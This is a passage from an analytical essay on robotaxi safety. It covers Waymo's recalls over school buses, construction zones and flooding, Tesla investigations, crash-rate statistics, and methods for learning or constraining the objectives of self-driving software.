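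In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replies that it has greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and has "received no citations since March 2026". The lack of citations is more informative in Austin than it would be elsewhere, because cameras on the city's buses record violations without a police officer present. In Atlanta, where the public schools have recorded six violations, a report depends on somebody noticing the car. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run.

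Waymo's update may have greatly reduced the incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update, and the following year contained up to 36 school weeks. At a constant weekly rate, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the update. NHTSA's notice gives neither the number of incidents nor the exact share that came later, but if that share was only just over half, the weekly rate fell by roughly three quarters, and by more than that per car if the fleet grew. Even so, a fix that fully worked would have left almost no incidents after the update.

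Waymo and its critics also disagree about how its cars compare with human drivers. Axios reported that Waymo believed its November update had made its cars better than people at stopping for school buses. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. He calls the figure back-of-the-envelope and doesn't show the calculation in that article. Waymo's recall filing mentions rates for human drivers but doesn't give them. A comparison would need the number of stopped buses each group met and the share it passed illegally. The human rate is not close to zero, as the five drivers who passed the bus on 12 January illustrate.

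Koopman would also expect a system trained end to end to struggle in rare situations with special rules, since a stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post. That may explain some of the incidents, but it fits the recalled behaviour less well, because those cars recognised the buses and yielded to them before driving on.

### Between the cones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about planned closures.

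On 18 May, seven Waymo robotaxis in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes where construction was under way. A passenger told CBS News that during a ride that month his car sped up despite construction signs and flashing lights, with police in pursuit (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo took its cars off the freeways on 19 May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June.

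In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars could enter construction zones and drive through them at speed because of "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards and/or failing to recognize" the zone. Failing to recognise the zone is a perception failure, but a car that prioritised avoiding another hazard may have recognised the zone and entered it anyway.

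The filing doesn't name the other hazards. One may have been slow traffic ahead, and the empty lane behind the cones could have looked like a safe way around it. If so, the cars were choosing the path with the lowest estimated collision risk, and the estimate gave too little weight to workers and machinery that might be further along the closed lane.

Waymo's only explanation for Phoenix is that the cars did not recognise the ramp signs. For the Bay Area, it gives two causes joined by "and/or", without saying which of the seven incidents each one explains. NHTSA published both the original filing of 17 June and the amended version of 2 July, and the wording is the same in each.

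Waymo's remedy addressed both causes. New software recognised construction zones better and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. A planner that accurately estimated the probability of being in one would slow down without being explicitly programmed to. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

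The sources differ on when the cars returned to freeways. Waymo states in its filing that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, four days before the last car received the update. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, dates the return to late July, and Newsradio WOOD's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) describes a two-month pause that ended in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The June date may refer to driving without paying passengers.

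The incursions began again in the autumn. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 cars entered closed freeway lanes after 1 October. Three of them did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo changed where its cars could drive to keep them away from closures. These were apparently the three cars that entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. California's DMV cited that incident and the attempt to pass the police traffic break on Interstate 280 when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November.

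The DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and pointed out that the November incidents happened after Waymo had fixed the faults that caused the May ones. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and that its service on ordinary streets continued safely. It then suspended freeway trips in other states too.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One covers driving in closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. Waymo attributes the problem to unusual circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with 11 incidents in about six weeks.

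The other recall concerns junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from view. The published account is short, but perhaps the software treated the instruction as cancelled once it could no longer detect the officer, much as Uber's software in Tempe discarded an object's history whenever its label changed. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

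### Tesla's software under investigation

In October 2024, NHTSA also opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in which Full Self-Driving was in use and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA wanted to know whether the software can detect poor visibility and respond properly. The problem is that a detector can miss more people while staying confident about what it does report.

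In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into traffic violations, covering about 2.9 million Teslas. Drivers and others had reported that cars using the software ran red lights or steered into oncoming lanes. Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so they probably had a fixed cause there, such as the position of a signal. Tesla told NHTSA that it had dealt with the problem at that junction.

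Both investigations concern software that a human driver is supposed to supervise, so a violation means the driver also failed to step in. The Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, has no such driver. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA opened an investigation of it one day after its launch in Austin, but doesn't say what prompted the investigation. An open investigation, like a recall query, doesn't establish a defect.

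### How often do robotaxis crash?

These failures should be weighed against a crash record that looks very good. The most detailed comparison comes from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found that driverless Waymo cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian, and 82% fewer that injured a cyclist, than human drivers in the same cities.

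In an earlier study, researchers from Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re used insurance claims, which have the advantage that an insurer has looked into who was responsible. In 25.3 million driverless miles, they found two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers, and nine property damage claims, compared with an expected 78.

Waymo had a hand in both studies, but police reports and insurance claims are hard for a company to manipulate, and the differences are too large for modest errors in the human benchmark to explain. The Los Angeles Times' own analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. (Its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but so many more of its cars were on the road that the total reveals little.)

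There is much less evidence on deaths. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would average about 2.4 deaths over 200 million miles, with a 9% chance of none. So Waymo's mileage is only just becoming large enough for a comparison, even before adjusting for the kinds of road its cars use.

The crash studies also don't cover the release that made cars drive past school buses, because the 56.7 million miles ended in January 2025, before that release. The comparison covered ordinary streets, not freeways. Koopman makes the general point that miles driven on earlier releases can't reveal a failure that a new release introduces.

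Even with up-to-date data, a crash rate would barely reflect failures like these. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14 million miles in the seven weeks when it received the 12 school-bus citations, or one citation per 1.2 million miles. If one illegal pass in 5,000 hit a child, 12 passes would lead to 0.0024 expected collisions, too few for any crash statistic to detect. The law forbids all 12 because drivers can't tell in advance which pass will hit a child.

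So Waymo's cars could be much safer than human drivers overall and still be worse at following particular rules. A reader of Koopman's article asked whether that trade is worth making if it saves lives overall. Nothing in the filings suggests that a car has to pass school buses to avoid collisions elsewhere, which makes the question easier, and Waymo's first fix was a change in priority that took a few weeks.

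### What the filings reveal about the objective

The failures in Waymo's filings differ in what the software had recognised when it went wrong. The table also includes a May 2026 recall that followed cars driving into flooded streets (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

| Recall | Did the software recognise the situation? | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Yes, but it misjudged what the bus wanted to do | Stopped or slowed, then drove on |
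| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Yes, as possibly impassable | Slowed but didn't stop, on faster roads |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | Not always | Entered and drove at speed |
| Officers directing traffic, November 2026 | Yes, until something hid the officer | Collided |

As Waymo describes the flooding fault, the car had detected water that it might not be able to cross, but under its objective, or whatever rule turned the detection into an action, slowing down was enough. Better detection would therefore not have prevented the fault. Either a better prediction or a better ranking would have prevented the school-bus fault. Together, these faults are fairly strong evidence against the view that driving failures are only failures of ability.

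It is much harder to infer an objective from behaviour alone. The braking rule $pH>B$ also works for staying out of a lane, with $p$ as the car's estimate of the chance that the lane is closed, $H$ as the penalty for entering a closed lane, and $B$ as the cost of staying out. Suppose $B$ is 10, and consider two cars:

- One is 90% sure that the lane is closed, but its penalty for entering is only 10, so $pH=9$.
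- The other has a penalty of 180, but thinks there is only a 5% chance that the lane is closed, so $pH$ is also 9.

Both cars drive between the cones, so a roadside witness could not tell which one needs a larger penalty and which needs to recognise cones. Waymo's "and/or" may mean that its engineers found some cars of each kind, or that they couldn't tell which kind they had. The second is a real possibility if a large network makes the decision without reporting a separate probability and penalty.

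Someone with access to the cars could tell the two explanations apart. They could present a car with a closure marked so plainly that $p$ must be close to 1, then vary how slow or crowded the open lane is. If the car still enters the closure, its penalty is too low. NHTSA can also demand internal records, and in its first school-bus investigation it asked how Waymo designs its system to comply with school-bus law. The answers could reveal more about the objective than anything Waymo has published.

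The filings also don't make clear what a word like "prioritize" refers to. It could mean an explicit ranking that an engineer wrote, a weight in a cost function, or a tendency that a network learned in training and that Waymo's staff call a priority as shorthand. Waymo had the school-bus fix ready within weeks of finding the problem, which suggests that engineers could edit the cause directly. But the freeway incursions resumed three months after the cars returned, which suggests that at least part of that problem was harder to edit.

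In December 2025, months before the cars entered the construction zones, Waymo described its onboard layer for blocking illegal paths. If the layer was running, it failed to block paths that crossed a line of cones at speed. It may have lacked a rule about closed lanes or ranked that rule too low. It may also have had the right rule but received a description of the road that omitted the closure, in which case it would have recorded the drive as lawful.

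## Can the objective be learned or restricted instead of written out?

Waymo's engineers could correct the school-bus fault by changing a priority, but only after cars had driven past buses. Driving involves too many such details for designers to anticipate, so researchers have tried to learn the objective from how people drive or what they approve of. Other methods use an imperfect objective but restrict what the car may do or where it may drive. A regulator can also leave the objective to the company and count crashes.

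### Copying human drivers

Most current systems start by imitating human drivers, which teaches a network a lot of traffic law without anyone writing out the rules. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that five networks trained only by imitation scored at least 99.8% for obeying traffic lights on the NAVSIM benchmark. The true figure may be lower, because the benchmark can ignore a sub-score in scenes where the human driver scored zero on it.

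Human drivers also break the law, and a network can copy that. In the NAVSIM recordings, Lian and colleagues found a driver in Singapore going the wrong way in the opposite lane and one in Las Vegas turning left against the light. *Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) reports speeding in more than 10% of the training scenes in nuPlan, another large collection of human driving. Developers can discard such clips, as NVIDIA does, but annotators or a program must first recognise the illegal driving, so developers still have to specify part of the law.

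Recordings also contain few emergencies. In *WOD-E2E* (2025), Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs for difficult scenes, such as debris on the road or a pedestrian behaving unexpectedly. Their automated search found 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of them. That leaves roughly one difficult mile in every 3,000, so a network could fail on every difficult mile and still have a very low average error.

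*Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) warns that a model trained by imitation can also learn features that accompany good driving without causing it. For example, a car that is already slowing down usually continues to slow down, so a network can predict much of the braking from the car's speed without detecting the pedestrian who caused it. According to Xu and colleagues, extrapolating a car's past motion, without camera images, can score well on the popular nuScenes dataset.

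Some methods collect better examples. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes one that adds noise to the expert's driving, so that the recordings include recoveries from small errors. In another, the expert takes over when the software predicts a risky situation. Both should reduce the network's tendency to drift into unfamiliar situations, but it still learns whatever habits the expert has.

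### Correcting the copy with written rules

Tang and colleagues trained a planner to imitate drivers, then improved it with a hand-written reward. Any collision or departure from the drivable area reduces the reward to zero. Otherwise, the reward is a weighted sum of terms such as comfort, progress and keeping to the speed limit. Someone still has to choose the weights, and the car can still trade some speeding for progress.

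They also found that a common training algorithm can undo the priorities in a reward. The algorithm tries several paths in the same scene, subtracts their average reward from each, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four paths earn 1, 1, 1 and 0 because the last one hits somebody. In another scene, four safe paths earn 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89 because the last one is slightly less comfortable. After the division, both groups become

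$$0.58,\quad 0.58,\quad 0.58,\quad -1.73$$

The algorithm therefore corrects the collision and the slight discomfort equally strongly. After imitation learning, nearly 80% of the groups contained no safety violation, so training concentrated on comfort. Dividing by a fixed number instead keeps the collision a hundred times as important as the discomfort in this example.

Lian and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning could improve on the human drivers. In scenes where the human had scored badly, their method raised the traffic-light score from 70.4% to 77.5% and the lane-keeping score from 46.2% to 66.5%. However, one of the comfort scores fell from 56.6% to 49.3%, and many of the violations copied from human drivers remained.

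A larger change appeared in a test with pedestrians. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, trained a model to imitate an expert driving in the CARLA simulator. The model never slowed down in test scenes where it should have done so to give way to a pedestrian. They then trained it with a reward based on three rules from the British Highway Code, covering safe speed, following distance and priority for vulnerable road users. The car gained a point for each rule it obeyed, lost a point for each one it broke, and also lost points for departing from the expert's action. The best version never broke the priority rule in the test, and its overall pass rate rose from 92.9% to 97.6%.

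This is weaker evidence against imitation than it seems. The expert was a scripted driving program, not a person, and the model imitated it badly. Its average throttle error was 47%, falling to about 19% after the second stage. It's also unclear how much the priority rule's own reward term contributed. Violations of the rule rose to 6.1% when the researchers left that term out, but they also rose to 5.4% and 4.4% when the researchers kept it and left out each of the other two rules in turn.

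The original problems with pedestrians and traffic law also remain. The priority rule counts as obeyed if the car starts to slow down, even if it doesn't give way. The rule applies only when a separate vision model detects someone waiting to cross in the camera image. If the model misses a pedestrian, the rule is inactive, so the error lowers neither the reward nor the test score.

### Inferring the reward from behaviour

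Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from driving to a reward that would explain it. A common version assumes that drivers usually choose the better of two options, but not always:

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=e^{R(A)-R(B)}$$

Here $R$ is the reward for each option, and the algorithm looks for the $R$ that makes the recorded choices most likely. Take the delivery van behind a solid line, with a penalty of 0.2 per second of delay. Passing wide takes 5 seconds, a delay penalty of 1, and puts the car 2.6 metres over the line. Suppose drivers are equally likely to wait or pass when they expect a wait of 60 seconds. Waiting then has a penalty of 12, so passing must have the same total. The penalty for crossing the line is therefore $(12-1)/2.6$, or about 4.2 per metre, instead of the 10 invented earlier.

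This is a sensible way to set weights for common trade-offs, but it works badly for rare disasters. Under the formula, drivers choose an option that is 20 points worse about once in 500 million choices. A million recorded choices without a collision therefore fit a collision penalty of 20 about as well as one of 5 million. How much drivers slow down near pedestrians also gives some information, but only if we know how much risk the drivers thought they were taking. Illegal habits distort the result too, since frequent speeding looks like evidence that the limit hardly matters.

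Knox and colleagues point out that methods for learning a reward traditionally learn only the weight of each factor, so a designer still has to list the factors. If the list omits pedestrians, the algorithm has to attribute drivers' caution at a crossing to something else, such as the paint on the road. A neural network can learn a reward without a list, but Knox and colleagues see no way to evaluate the result without already knowing the right reward, although their eight checks could catch some of the faults.

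Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, starts from a reward that somebody has written. It treats that reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind:

$$P(R_{\text{true}}\mid R_{\text{written}})\propto P(R_{\text{written}}\mid R_{\text{true}})\,P(R_{\text{true}})$$

Suppose a designer tests a reward in a simulated town without school buses, and the reward has no penalty for passing a bus with its stop arm extended. The omission is no evidence of what the designer wants, because the penalty would never have applied in that town. If the software assigns a 50% chance that the true penalty is 1,000 and a 50% chance that it is zero, the expected penalty for passing such a bus is 500. The car should then wait, even if waiting has a penalty of 5.

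Making a car uncertain about its objective is an attractive way to handle what the designers left out, but the car can only be uncertain about the value of features it represents. If it doesn't detect a school bus's extended stop arm, this uncertainty won't make it cautious about the arm. If it treats every unfamiliar object as a possible disaster, it may also stop for a plastic bag.

### Learning from judges

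Judging a drive is often easier than defining a good one. For the Waymo dataset, trained raters scored three possible paths in each difficult scene. Each path started with 10 points and lost 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, though raters could deduct more for several faults at once. The raters were therefore applying a written specification, with the same basic deduction for an illegal turn as for a collision.

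The benchmark scores a new path by comparing it with the rated ones. For a car travelling at 11 metres per second or more, it allows a difference of 4 metres along the road after 3 seconds. If the best path stops 2 metres before a pedestrian crossing, a path that stops 2 metres into it can get the same score at that moment. The minimum score is 4 points, even for a path that hits somebody.

Xu and colleagues report that Poutine, a model trained with this score as its reward, scored 7.99, the highest among the methods they describe. AutoVLA, whose reward was based on distance from the human path, scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the reward, but the models also had different training data, and a similar model without reinforcement learning scored 7.74.

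Human ratings are slow to collect, so researchers also rate driving with language models that can process images. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on 1,083 short drives that people had labelled reasonable or unreasonable. The table gives the chance that each judge scores a randomly chosen reasonable drive above a randomly chosen unreasonable one. Guessing would give 50%.

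| Judge | Correct ranking |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 56.6% |
| Fixed rules | 57.7% |
| DriveJudge | 78.9% |

GPT-5.4 classified 76.7% of the drives correctly at one threshold, but 76.7% of the drives were reasonable, so a judge that approved every drive would have done as well. Newer models may do better. The test was also unusually hard for the fixed rules, because the researchers had selected drives in which people scored badly under those rules.

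DriveJudge uses a language model only to decide which rules matter in a scene. Ordinary code then calculates how well the path obeys each of them:

$$S=\frac{\sum_m g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_m g_m w_m}$$

For rule $m$, $s_m$ is the compliance score, $w_m$ is a fixed weight, and $g_m$ is the relevance that the language model assigns, from 0 to 1. The model can set the relevance of lane keeping to 0 when a car moves around a parked van, which is a promising way to handle exceptions that nobody wrote down. But the seven rules cover collisions, lanes, direction, progress and comfort, not red lights or giving way to pedestrians. The judge also receives labelled object boxes and a lane map, so the test doesn't show how it would perform when a pedestrian is missing from its input.

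A reward can also be learned from people's preferences between paths. In *DriveCritic* (2025), people preferred the human driver's path to an alternative in 91.7% of pairs where one path kept to the lane better and the other made more progress, but in 60.4% of pairs that differed only in progress. A learned reward may therefore be more reliable for deciding whether to leave the lane than for deciding how fast to go.

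### Road rules that nobody wrote

Some traffic rules exist because they help everyone reach their destinations without crashing, so cars might learn them without being told. Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, gave simulated cars 1 point for reaching their destination and deducted 1 for a collision or leaving the road. Smaller penalties encouraged speed and smooth control. The reward had no terms for lanes, traffic lights or right of way.

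The cars nevertheless learned to keep to lanes and use traffic lights, mainly when traffic was dense and their sensors were unreliable. A car alone at a junction gained nothing by stopping, and a car with good sensors could sometimes cross safely on red. Randomly dropping 25% or 50% of the lidar readings made the cars follow lanes more consistently, though training went badly at 75%. At a junction modelled on a real one, cars gave way to whichever car had arrived first about 85% of the time.

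Cars kept a safe distance 98.45% of the time, compared with 99.56% for human drivers in recordings. The test was lenient because it assumed the vehicle ahead would never brake. Under that assumption, two cars at the same speed would need no gap, whereas even the least demanding of the earlier formulas requires 7 metres at 72 km/h.

The conventions that the cars learn can be arbitrary. The cars received the traffic light as a number with no fixed meaning, and the researchers worked out afterwards which number the cars treated as red. On a one-way highway, the faster cars settled on the right, although faster cars normally use the left in countries that drive on the right. An arbitrary convention works if every car follows it, but human drivers already have their own. The Tartu cars had the same problem in 2026 when they gave way on the main road.

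Pal and colleagues also added pedestrians, with the usual penalty for a collision, and most cars stayed more than 6 metres away from them. Cars may not learn a stricter legal duty if breaking it rarely causes a crash. Stopping for a school bus on an empty street takes time and almost never prevents a collision, so a reward for quick, crash-free trips does little to teach it.

### Overruling the policy

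Instead of improving the objective, engineers can add a separate program that checks each action before the car carries it out. Mehdipour and colleagues review several ways to design such checks. One uses a control barrier function, which is positive in safe states and reaches zero at the edge of danger. For a person standing $d$ metres ahead of a car with speed $v$ and maximum braking $b$, the function could be

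$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2b}$$

This is the distance that would remain after the hardest possible stop. The check requires $h$ to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero, so that $dh/dt\geq-\alpha h$ for some chosen $\alpha$. If the car brakes at rate $u$, the condition becomes

$$u\geq b\left(1-\frac{\alpha h}{v}\right)$$

At 14 metres per second, with $b=7$ and $\alpha=1$, the check requires no braking at 28 metres, half the maximum at 21 metres, and the maximum at 14 metres. If the car starts with $h$ positive and the check always applies, $h$ never becomes negative. The car can therefore stop in time whatever the policy proposes, even if the policy's reward is badly wrong.

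The proof assumes that the person stays put, the brakes work as expected, and $d$ is correct. If the software calculates a distance of 14 metres when the person is only 11 metres away, the car will hit them at 6.5 metres per second even under full braking. If the detector misses the person, the check approves every action. Pedestrian autobrake, a simple check of this kind on a human driver, has the same weakness on dark roads.

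Some guarantees also depend on how other road users behave. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a set of contracts that rules out collisions as long as every road user follows them, but a child running into the road will not follow them.

A check that enforces traffic law needs formal rules and priorities, so these still have to be specified. The check also cannot stop the car whenever rules conflict, because stopping is dangerous in some places, such as on a level crossing. Checks are more useful for a few clear prohibitions than for the whole traffic code.

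### Keeping the car where it works

A limited operating domain makes the objective shorter. A car that drives only on freeways rarely needs a rule for zebra crossings, and one that operates only by day doesn't have to detect people at night. The developer's tests then support a guarantee that applies only while the car stays within the tested conditions.

A car can easily enforce limits on where and when it drives by checking a map and a clock. Limits that depend on fog, floodwater or newly closed lanes are harder to enforce because the car has to perceive them, often in conditions that make perception worse. Taylor and colleagues' weather estimators struggled with fog, and Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes even after the company had changed where they could drive.

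Suppose fog is too thick for a car on 1% of trips. The software detects the fog on 90% of those trips and gives a false warning on 2% of the others. In 10,000 trips, the car leaves its domain undetected 10 times and stops unnecessarily 198 times. Making the warning more sensitive reduces the missed cases but increases the unnecessary stops, the same trade-off as in detecting pedestrians.

A driverless car that recognises the boundary must also respond, for example by pulling over or asking for remote assistance, and it may have to do so in fog on a freeway. Its objective therefore has to cover at least a safe exit from conditions in which it was never supposed to drive.

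A smaller domain doesn't remove the rare events inside it. If 0.03% of miles are difficult, as in Waymo's search, a fleet that drives two million miles a week will cover about 600 difficult ones. Restricting the domain still seems one of the most practical measures, because a developer can expand it gradually and a regulator can shrink it quickly, as California did on its freeways.

### Counting crashes instead

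A regulator could avoid specifying good driving altogether and require a crash rate below a human benchmark. Suppose a company claims fewer than $\lambda$ crashes per mile, and its cars drive $m$ miles without one. If crashes are independent and the true rate is $\lambda$, the chance of such a clean record is $e^{-\lambda m}$. To support the claim at 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%. This gives the same rule of thumb as for missed pedestrians:

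$$m\geq\frac{\ln 20}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}$$

The table applies this to several rates. The last column assumes a fleet that drives two million miles a week.

| Claimed rate | Crash-free miles needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One crash per 500,000 miles | 1.5 million | 5 days |
| One crash per 10 million miles | 30 million | 15 weeks |
| 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US average | 250 million | 2.4 years |
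| A tenth of that death rate | 2.5 billion | 24 years |

A single death raises the requirement in the third row from 250 million miles to about 395 million. Each major software release needs fresh evidence, so a company can show that each release has a low rate of minor crashes but can hardly show that it has a low death rate.

Choosing what to count is also a decision about the objective. Knox and colleagues discuss miles per disengagement, the distance driven for each time the safety driver takes over. A cautious safety driver takes over more often, which can make this figure worse while preventing collisions. Knox and colleagues suggest combining it with miles per collision, but each figure covers only distance and one kind of bad event, so neither includes blocking an ambulance or passing illegally without hurting anyone.

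If a car is judged by its outcomes, nobody has to define a safe distance or guess what a pedestrian wants. If the car hits a pedestrian, the crash counts even if the software never detected them, as long as someone reports it. But an engineer can't work out from a crash rate how fast a car should pass a parked van. The rate combines the results of millions of decisions, most of which would have ended without a crash whatever the car did. To train the car, the engineer has to score individual decisions, which again requires a reward, a set of examples or a judge.
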